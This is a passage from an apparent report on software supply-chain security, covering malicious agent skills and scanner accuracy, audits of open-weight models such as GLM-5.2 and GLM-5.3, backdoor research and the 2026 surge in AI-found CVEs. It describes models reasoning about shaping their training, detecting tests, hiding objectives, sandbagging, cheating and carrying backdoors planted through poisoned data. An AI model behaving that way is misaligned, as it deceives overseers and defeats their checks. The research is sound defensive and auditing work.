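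In a snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May, Koc and colleagues found that at least one of the three scanners had flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three had flagged only 0.69%. ClawScan's final ratings were 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious.

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan rated malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. Of the skills rated suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%. However, a language model made the final ratings, so they can't show which scanner was right.

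Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a specific concern that a person ought to review, even if it wasn't malicious.

| Scanner | Share of concerning skills it flagged | Share of its flags that people agreed with |
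|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% |

People judged that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged needed review. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an older archive, so the rates may differ across the whole registry. VirusTotal's result also looks worse than it should, because many of the concerns were not about malware.

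*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on a task closer to catching malware, using 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, with the help of a language model, caught 85% of the malicious skills but flagged 40 of the 60 harmless ones. Another tool, YARA, flagged 49 harmless skills.

A false alarm rate that high makes a warning nearly useless. If 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner with the same error rates as Cisco's would flag 85 malicious skills and 6,600 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 80 would be right. Even if 12% were malicious, as Koi found in early February, only about one warning in seven would be right. The false alarm rate may be lower for ordinary skills than for the 60 in the test, but it would have to be much lower before users could simply avoid everything the scanner flags.

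### Why written instructions are harder to scan than code

Only about 10% of the skills that Koc and colleagues examined included code files. The rest of what an agent receives is mostly prose, and a scanner has no short list of dangerous phrases to look for. A program usually has to call one of a limited number of functions to run a command or send data, and a scanner can search for those functions. But an author writing in English can ask an agent to do the same thing in countless ways, or spread the request over several harmless-looking sentences.

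The same instruction may also be legitimate in one skill and harmful in another. A skill that summarises email has to read private messages and send the result somewhere. SkillSpector's warnings about data leaving the computer were slightly more common among skills that ClawScan rated clean than among those it rated suspicious. A reviewer has to compare what such a skill does with its stated purpose and with what its user would expect.

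Checking a skill is difficult even when its author is honest. ClawScan rated a skill for controlling Roku televisions as suspicious, although a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. Koc and colleagues considered the skill genuine, but it could receive commands through Telegram and on the computer itself, which it disclosed poorly, and it lacked clear controls on who could send them.

The harmful part may be outside the skill. The TradingView skills sent users to another website for the command, and the fake financial adviser fetched its product list each time somebody used it. The publisher could change the command or the list after the skill had passed a scan. In the January attacks, some of the malware was in a password-protected archive that antivirus programs could not open, although the password was in the instructions.

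Finally, a skill's effect depends on the agent that reads it. An instruction to delete old files may do nothing if the agent lacks permission, or cause serious damage if the agent has access to the whole disk. Models may also interpret the instruction differently. Koc and colleagues think that running a skill in a sandbox and watching its actions gives the most accurate signal, but is expensive to do for a whole registry.

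People can sometimes quickly see what scanners miss, as OpenSourceMalware's researchers did. If reading a skill takes ten minutes, one person would need about 10,900 hours, or six years of full-time work, to read all 65,175 skills that were on ClawHub in June. But Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads, and one person could read that tenth in about seven months.

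A small paid team could therefore have reviewed the skills behind nearly half of all downloads. The team would also have to check every update, and it would miss some problems, particularly in skills with a lot of code. It would do little about newly uploaded malware unless it read skills before publication. At ten minutes each, reading the skills from March that were still listed in June would have kept about 29 people busy for that month.

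### Why malware is found faster than accidental flaws

Malware in agent-related packages has often been discovered within hours or days. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The malware searched for passwords and keys, partly by instructing AI agents on the victim's computer. npm removed those versions after about five hours. The following month, an update to postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, began secretly copying users' messages to its author. A security company reported it about a week later.

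By contrast, the accidental flaws in older open-source projects lasted about four years on average. One reason for the difference is that malware has to do something to benefit the attacker, such as contact a server, copy a file or send a message, and each action leaves traces that somebody may notice. An accidental flaw may have no visible effect until an attacker uses it.

Attackers also tend to reuse their work. The malicious skills on ClawHub shared instructions, accounts and servers, so each discovery helped researchers find others. Accidental flaws can have a common cause too, as in OpenClaw's messaging adapters, but developers don't usually make hundreds of copies of a faulty program, as an attacker might to reach more victims.

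Malware is easier to agree about and act on than accidental flaws. Security companies watch public registries because catching an attack brings them customers and publicity. Once they have shown that a skill steals passwords, the registry can delete it without waiting for its author. An accidental flaw needs a repair that doesn't break the program, and the maintainer may dispute that it is a flaw.

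Finding malware within days can still be too late. The fake "clawhub" skill had thousands of downloads before its removal. A download doesn't prove that anyone ran the malware, but removing a skill doesn't recover any passwords it has stolen. An accidental flaw, by contrast, may last for years without anyone exploiting it.

These detection times also cover only the malware that somebody caught, much of which was crude. ClawHub was so new that none of its malware could have been there for long. Finding the better-hidden backdoor in xz took five weeks and some luck. A patient attacker could publish a useful skill or server with a missing permission check and exploit that flaw later. Reviewers who found the flaw might never learn that it was deliberate.

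## What can outsiders check in an open-weight release?

Outsiders can download an open-weight model, scan its files for malware and run any tests they like on it. They can't read the model as they would read a program, and they usually lack the records that would explain its behaviour. Auditors have learned a lot about a few prominent models this way, but they can miss a hidden behaviour if their tests don't trigger it.

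### Why weights are not like source code

Someone who reads a line of code can often work out why the programmer wrote it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a model's weights (its trained parameters). It changes billions of them slightly, over and over, until the model's output improves, so a single weight rarely has a purpose that a reader could check.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a complete account of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. One obstacle is that models store many concepts in limited space. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that, as a result, two parts of a model can have a strong connection even if they are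 never active together. An auditor reading the weights might think such a connection is important when it does nothing useful. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a network with one layer, while large models have dozens of layers.

Auditors who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't watch the tests or quietly switch to another version. They can also record the model's internal activity, or retrain it and see what changes. With a hosted model, outsiders can do only what the company allows.

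### What a release leaves out

Developers seldom publish everything that went into a model. For example, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, as undisclosed.

| Usually missing | What an auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model learned from poisoned or private material, or had already seen the questions in a test |
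| Training code and settings | Whether the process that the developer describes really produced these weights |
| Filtering records | What the developer removed from the data, and what harmful material it missed |
| Versions saved during training | When a behaviour appeared, and which stage of training caused it |

Even a complete release would be hard to verify. Auditors could check it most reliably by repeating the training and comparing the results, but for a large model this would cost more than most of them could afford.

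### Checking the files

Loading a model's files can be dangerous, even if nobody goes on to use the model. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions that a computer may carry out when it loads the file. People have found numerous malicious repositories of this kind on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the site's scanner relies on lists of permitted and forbidden patterns that can't be complete, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025). As with ClawHub's scanners, a clean result doesn't prove that a file is safe.

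A better solution is a format with no room for instructions, such as safetensors, which stores only the weights and some basic labels. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, uses it on the *GLM-5.3* release page. Users still need other software to run the model, including packages that may have known flaws, and some releases come with their own code. Auditors can examine all of this software as they would any other program. But a safetensors file can pass every malware scan and still contain a model trained to sabotage its user's work.

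### Testing what a model does

Some of the most detailed outside tests of open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers, without using Z.ai's online service.

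CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers three subjects on which Z.ai had reported no test results: the model's skill at cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking when it works as an agent, and its safeguards against misuse. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, but it was less robust than American closed models against attacks CAISI developed specially.

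CAISI also tested Z.ai's own claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. CAISI reproduced the company's scores on a science test and a mathematics test, but on an unpublished software test GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell whether the model had seen the questions in public coding tests during training or whether CAISI's test measures a different skill.

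The safeguard results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. CAISI warns that anyone running their own copy can also remove its tendency to refuse. An auditor can do the same to study what an open-weight model would do for a determined attacker. CAISI did something similar for three closed models by testing versions with some safeguards switched off, but an ordinary outsider couldn't have obtained those versions.

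### Outside findings about GLM-5.3

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's cyber capabilities, and planned to release them about two weeks after launch. Researchers at Anthropic then tested its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the AI testing company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and sometimes violated its instructions.

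Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of an open one. CAISI has a political mandate, since NIST says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. With open weights, a sceptic who has the hardware can run the same model and try to reproduce the results, whereas a hosted model may have changed since it was tested. Sceptics can't repeat CAISI's private tests, though, because they have no access to the questions.

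Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety laboratory Apollo Research, were reading transcripts of ordinary tests when they noticed GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning, unprompted, about how its actions might affect future training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In one pattern, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later.

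In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep training from changing those goals. Z.ai may have known about this tendency, but Apollo's report let everyone else study it.

Apollo may not have needed the weights. Its researchers found the pattern by reading what the model wrote, which they could also have done with a hosted model that showed its full reasoning. Many closed models show users only a summary. Open weights guarantee that outsiders can see all of the written reasoning, but they don't show why the model reasons this way. Højmark and Newman guess that the tendency grew out of the model's reasoning about how it would be scored in training. To test that guess, researchers would need to study versions of the model saved during training, as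 Højmark and Newman recommend.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes this problem in Chinese models, but Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score for recognising tests, at nearly 80%. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model, open or closed, will act in real use.

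### Can auditors find a behaviour that somebody has hidden?

Researchers test what outsiders can find by training a model to have a secret behaviour and asking people who don't know the secret to investigate. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but a fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not.

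That result supports openness, but it doesn't show that weights alone are enough for an audit. Open-weight releases rarely include the training data, and the experiment can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights. Also, only one team lacked access, and it might have failed for some other reason.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and trained each model not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

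The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% using its best method. In that method, a second AI model wrote many different texts, which the model under investigation continued without the usual conversation format. This sometimes revealed things the model had learned to hide when answering a user.

Methods that examined or altered a model's internal activity did less well. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models most strongly trained not to confess, they made the agent slightly worse, partly because misleading results distracted it.

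Weights are still useful to auditors. Anyone who has them can make a model continue raw text or begin its answer with chosen words, which the companies that host closed models often don't allow. The most successful methods in the experiment relied on this control, even though they didn't involve looking inside the model.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour as on the search method. Across all the methods, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received training that penalised disclosing it. An auditor of a real model wouldn't know which group the model resembled.

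The scoring was generous too, because one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. A real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right. But the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

False accusations were a serious problem in an experiment led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors the weights of five models. Two had learned to hide their abilities in certain tests, and the other three were honest but had odd behaviours meant to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the deceptive models and accused all three honest ones. When they were allowed to retrain the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average from tossing a coin.

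Retraining was more useful as a remedy. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the hidden abilities of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so someone with the weights can undo this kind of deception without being able to tell whether it was there. The deception in the experiment was designed to be easy to reverse with a password, and deception that arose another way might be harder to correct.

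### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoored model can behave normally until its trigger appears, so auditors may have to guess the trigger. If the trigger is one of 100,000 names and they test 1,000, they have a 1% chance of trying the right one. A smarter search might do better, but there is a theoretical limit to what any search can achieve.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that approves or refuses loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to people who want a loan.

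The paper proves two kinds of result, which differ in what the auditor can see.

Testing a model without examining its weights can miss a backdoor. A company can add a backdoor to any classifier by making it check whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor changes the answer only when the signature is valid. If the signature scheme is secure, an auditor who can query both the original classifier and the altered one as often as they like still has practically no chance of finding an input on which the two differ. This result does not guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights.

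**Testing with full access.** In two simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and all the training data. The two types are models that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company trains the model exactly as promised on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient method can then distinguish the result from a model without a backdoor.

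These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. For the simple models, these problems include some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and some about finding a hidden pattern in random data. Cryptographers widely believe that these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

The full-access proof matters most for open-weight releases. If its assumptions hold, it rules out a general test that would certify any model as free of backdoors. It also shows that publishing the data and code may not be enough to reveal a backdoor, because the attack leaves both unchanged. The proof doesn't cover large language models or show that anyone has planted such a backdoor, and a real attacker might use a cruder one that auditors could find.

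Goldwasser and colleagues discuss several ways to limit the danger without detecting the backdoor. The developer could prove that it trained the model correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose. This would take a lot of computation, and it works only if the customer already knows exactly how the training should go. Users could retrain the model a little, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive that. They could also add random noise to each input, but this helps only if they know roughly how large a change the attacker makes.

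### Would the training data settle the matter?

Access to the training data would let an auditor answer many questions, but harmless-looking data can still teach a model something unwanted. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrated this with small open-weight models and lists of numbers. They told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists for a user called Michael, none of which contained German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists still answered in English.

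The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for other users. Training on the suspicious data alone had not created a backdoor, but after training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael and none in German when it didn't.

The researchers suggest that in the first set of lists, where the influence of German always comes with both the number task and the name Michael, the model mostly connects it with the task. This would explain why it has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without that influence, so only the name can account for the difference. The model would then carry the connection with the name into other conversations.

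The effect also occurred with more worrying behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on small tasks under an instruction that encouraged it. Training on those examples alone left the rate of broader misbehaviour at 6.7%, about the same as before. When only a fifth of the examples involved cheating, the rate under that instruction rose to 15.7%.

An auditor who read the number lists would probably have seen nothing wrong, and one who tested the first set on its own would have been falsely reassured. Finding the backdoor by testing would require the whole mixture and the means to train a model on it. The experiments used small models and brief additional training, so the effect may differ in a large model's full training.

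### What interpretability can deliver

If auditors could see what a model was computing, they would depend less on guessing triggers or interpreting its training data. However, a complete explanation of a model's computation now seems further off. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from that goal towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

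Translating a model's internal activity into text has proved more practical than explaining every mechanism. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

They are also becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If open-weight models develop the same way, outsiders will find it harder to repeat what Apollo did with GLM-5.3 by reading transcripts.

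Outsiders can try some of the new tools on open-weight models. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey present an improved method for showing which concepts a model represents partway through processing a text. They have published the code and a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27b, an open-weight Chinese model, though they describe the work as preliminary. Outsiders cannot apply such a tool to a closed model without the developer's help. Even with an open model, an auditor may learn nothing about a backdoor from the model's internal activity unless the text includes the trigger.

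### Which models get examined?

No one seems to have counted how many open-weight models outsiders have seriously examined, but the share must be tiny. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, many of them altered versions of others. CAISI has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models or groups of models since 2025, including those of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, later, Kimi K3. All six cover models from only three developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai.

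Other evaluators often choose the same models. AISI tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model in that field, and it planned to test Kimi K3 next. Testing the most capable models is a sensible way to look for the greatest dangers, and choosing the same ones lets evaluators compare results. But somebody who runs a small model, or a stranger's modified copy of a famous one, probably can't assume that anyone has tested it.

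Open weights have also helped researchers learn about models in general. Sheshadri et al. and Taylor et al. built their test models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, and Clarke et al. used Qwen and Gemma. Others can repeat or improve on this work without asking a company for access, so its benefits may extend to models that nobody has audited individually.

### Copies that nobody can recall

When outsiders find a serious problem in an open-weight model, its developer can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one from people who already have it. The weights are files on their computers and work without any contact with the developer. Hugging Face could delete its copy, but users could share theirs elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which explicitly allows users to redistribute it.

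Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, because many users are slow to install fixes. But a program can check for updates or install them automatically, while a weights file can't. The company behind a hosted model can replace it for every user at once. If auditors discover that an open-weight model helps attackers, people who want that help are the most likely to keep the old version.

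Permanent copies help auditors because the developer can't remove the evidence or change the model before someone else checks a finding. They also make it harder for users to get a fix, because people publish compressed and retrained copies under new names, and correcting the original doesn't change those copies. A user can try to retrain their own copy, but may have no reliable way to confirm that the problem is gone.

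## Has automated bug finding made up for the shortage of reviewers?

Automated tools now find flaws in widely used public code much faster than human reviewers did. But they have not made up for the shortage of people who check whether a reported flaw is real and fix it, and in some projects they have made it worse.

The new tools are AI agents that search for bugs. Unlike a fuzzer or a conventional scanner, an agent can work out from the code how somebody might abuse it, then write an attack to test the idea. The test removes many false alarms before a person sees the report. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that by October 2025 agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help.

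### The surge of 2026

Lbath's team, from NIST and two universities, compared the CVE records of 2026 with those of earlier years.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of scored records rated high or critical | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
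| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (to October) |

The increase sped up during the year, from 4,302 records in January to 16,949 in October. It affected every type of vulnerability, whereas fuzzing is mainly good at finding memory errors.

People also reported more very old bugs. Among bugs of known age, reports of high- or critical-severity bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase came from growth in records of all kinds, since the October total was more than four times the monthly average for 2025. But old bugs' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2–3% of those in other software, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for public code in general.

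The figures on finders suggest that AI has let many newcomers do work that used to take rare skill. The share of credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 70%. However, only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder at all, and the researchers counted names rather than people, so someone who reports a flaw under a new pseudonym would count as a first-time finder.

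### How much of the surge comes from AI?

AI probably caused much of the surge, but this can't be proved from the records. In each quarter of 2026, only 2.4–2.8% of records named an AI system as the finder. Growth in the number of records that did so accounts for about 4% of the total increase. The 4% is a minimum, because most records don't mention any tool.

The timing is better evidence. From 2019 to 2025, the number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software never grew by more than 30% in a year. In 2026 it nearly tripled, just as capable bug-finding agents became widely available.

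Other causes may have contributed to the increase in CVE records. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) supplied two-thirds of it, and an issuer can publish more records by recording flaws that it used to fix quietly. Developers are also using AI to produce more code, which gives bug finders more to examine. New programs with many flaws add to the total, but the 433 CVE records that OpenClaw received in its first five months of disclosures make up less than 1% of the increase. Flaws in new code cannot explain the rise in reports of bugs more than ten years old.

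The increase in severity is harder to attribute to AI because it started earlier. With the mix of issuers held constant, the share of records rated high or critical rose from 38% to 46% between 2023 and 2025, and was 57% in the four months to October 2026. Records that credited an AI system were about as severe as other records from the same issuers. This might mean that AI makes little difference to severity, or that people also used AI to find many of the other flaws without saying so.

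### What happened to curl

The history of curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, shows how quickly bug reports made with AI improved and how much work even good ones create. Phones, cars, televisions and many other devices contain curl, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates it has about thirty billion installations. A team of six assesses its security reports.

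In April 2019, curl began a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. Over nearly seven years, it uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. For most of that time, over 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed people who submitted whatever an AI model produced, and he wrote about the problem in July 2025 in *Death by a thousand slops*, on his blog daniel.haxx.se. The team could spend a long time debunking an invented flaw, and banning or publicly ridiculing the senders did not stop such reports.

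Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports, and curl still offers no rewards. The number of reports dropped sharply for a few weeks, but from about March a different kind began to arrive. In April, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk was no longer the problem. In *The pressure*, a post from the first half of the year, he wrote that curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025, and that the quality of the reports was higher than ever.

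Ending the bounty may have removed some of the junk, but it can't explain why strangers then sent twice as many reports for no money. Better AI models are a more likely reason. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on these reports, and his wife had become worried about his hours. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that its members could rest. They knew of no resulting attacks, but outsiders who found a flaw that month had no normal way to report it.

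On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which she found with help from the company's new OSS Scanner. When curl uploaded a file, a malicious server could make it use memory it had already released, and in rare conditions could then run its own code on the user's computer. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely, but the team still brought forward the release of *curl 8.23.0*, which contained 24 security fixes, by two weeks.

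Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and keeps only the more serious ones private until a fix is ready. Stenberg hopes that more people will help to assess and repair the publicly reported flaws. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit them, but says the team has to do something to survive.

### Are AI reports now mostly right?

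AI reports are now mostly right that something is wrong with the code, but they often exaggerate how much it matters. In November, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic's scanner sent curl a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The team's verdicts were:

- five vulnerabilities, all of low severity
- 36 ordinary bugs with no real effect on security
- three reports of things that were not bugs
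- one report that was completely wrong, and whose suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Therefore, 11% of the reports were valid by one standard and 91% by another. The team had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, so the same reports might have scored better a year earlier.

Stenberg noticed that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into. Raymond's argument for open source relied heavily on users noticing when something breaks, and those users would never have reported most of these problems. Finding them can be an advantage, because attackers look for situations that ordinary users avoid. But some reports to curl described combinations of options so odd that probably nobody will ever use them, and the team still had to read every report.

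In their comparison of public records, Lbath and colleagues note that roughly 5% of curl's 2025 reports were confirmed, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not a measure of AI's progress over a year. Curl's figure covers everything that strangers sent in, including guesses by people who hoped for a reward. WolfSSL's comes from a company post about an Anthropic security initiative, so it probably covers reports from one careful source.

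Larger samples also suggest that the bugs good systems report are usually real. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. Open-weight models can be accurate too. In another test, 94.5% of the reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced with a published harness were true.

These percentages measure how often a report is right, not how many flaws the system missed, so a project can receive only accurate reports and still contain most of its flaws. The first scan of curl with Mythos Preview found one low-severity problem. That scan missed the serious flaw, unless developers added it later.

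### Does the surge vindicate openness?

The surge is strong evidence that widely used public code had not been thoroughly reviewed. wolfSSL says that colleagues, outside researchers and compliance auditors had all examined its code, yet Mythos Preview's findings led to eight new CVE records. The earlier reviews may well have removed many other flaws.

Supporters of openness can reply that public code could be searched as soon as somebody had the means. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November, and outsiders could not have read the source of closed products in the same way. Curl benefits from having public code even after it fixes a flaw. Stenberg says that as soon as the project announces its fixes, many people use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or for gaps in the fixes, which a closed vendor would have to organise itself.

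The owners of code, who could always read it, seem to have gained the most from automated bug finding. Anthropic reported in May that a release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies sell mainly closed software. Anthropic has an interest in advertising its model's successes, but Lbath and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the CVE records. Records issued by vendors and projects for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, rose only 1.6 times.

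That comparison is weaker than it looks because the organisation that issues a record often did not find the flaw. Curl issues its own CVE records, so a flaw that an outsider finds in curl counts as one found by its owner. The direct accounts from vendors are better evidence, and they suggest that a company can benefit from automated search without publishing its code.

Openness therefore matters most when the owner can't or won't search for bugs. A volunteer project may have no money for the best tools, and a careless vendor may not want to know. If the code is public, somebody else can search it, but possibly nobody will. Anthropic chose to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet, and few agent plugins would qualify. Cheap public models make it easier for anyone to check an obscure plugin, but people still need a reason to check it and a maintainer who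 will read the result.

Ten people using AI tools may be less likely to find a flaw than ten independent reviewers. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding it and they work independently, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If they all use the same model and it misses the same flaws every time, the chance stays at 30%. The real figure is probably in between, since people give models different instructions and tools.

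### Have attackers gained as much?

Through mid-2026, public records contained little evidence that attackers had gained as much as defenders. Since September, attackers have used AI more, but mainly to exploit familiar weaknesses.

Lbath and colleagues measured how long attackers took to exploit a flaw once it had a CVE record. They used a catalogue of flaws for which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has reliable evidence of attacks. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, attackers had exploited 24–30% of these flaws by the day the record appeared, with no upward trend. Public code for exploiting flaws appeared slightly later in 2026, after a median of five days, compared with one or two in 2020 to 2025.

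The number of attacks can change while the median delay stays the same. If attackers exploited ten new flaws in one month and thirty in another, each three days after its record was published, the median would be three days in both months. The measurement also leaves out flaws that attackers first exploit after more than 90 days, and it covers only records published up to mid-July.

According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). This was still the case on 3 November, although the head of the NCSC expected it to change (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen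 markedly since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

The NCSC's two November statements can both be true, because the first concerned a rise in exploitation to match the wave of newly discovered flaws and the second concerned attacks that used AI. The agency said that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, which made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But it said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Most of the rise may therefore have little to do with AI's ability to find unknown flaws in public code, since attackers can succeed by trying old flaws on thousands of computers.

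Open code does give attackers one advantage, because projects often add a fix to their public repository before users can install it, and the change can reveal the flaw. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which Mythos Preview turned public patches for browsers into working attacks within hours. The open-weight GLM-5.3 produced attacks on six releases of Firefox using only what was public when each release came out. Attackers can also compare two versions of a closed program to find what changed, but they normally have to wait until the vendor releases the new one.

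AI may also make it more likely that an attacker and an auditor find the same flaw. Rescorla's case for disclosing flaws depended on this being fairly likely. A 2017 estimate put the chance that someone else would find a secretly held flaw at only about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public. If such coincidences are becoming common, the case for searching public code is much stronger than when Rescorla wrote, but keeping a flaw secret for 90 days while the software's owner prepares a fix is riskier.

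## Which ways of reporting flaws lead to fixes?

Developers fix most of the flaws found by automated testing built into their own work, and most of those that a skilled team reports a few at a time with proof. They have fixed a much smaller share of the flaws that outsiders report in bulk. Lbath and colleagues compared nine sets of reports. The senders included Anthropic, which has reported thousands of flaws, and FuzzingBrain, a team that uses AI to set up fuzzing. The figures for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes within 90 days, while the others count all fixes up to the date shown.

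| Programme | What it is | Reports | Fixed | Share |
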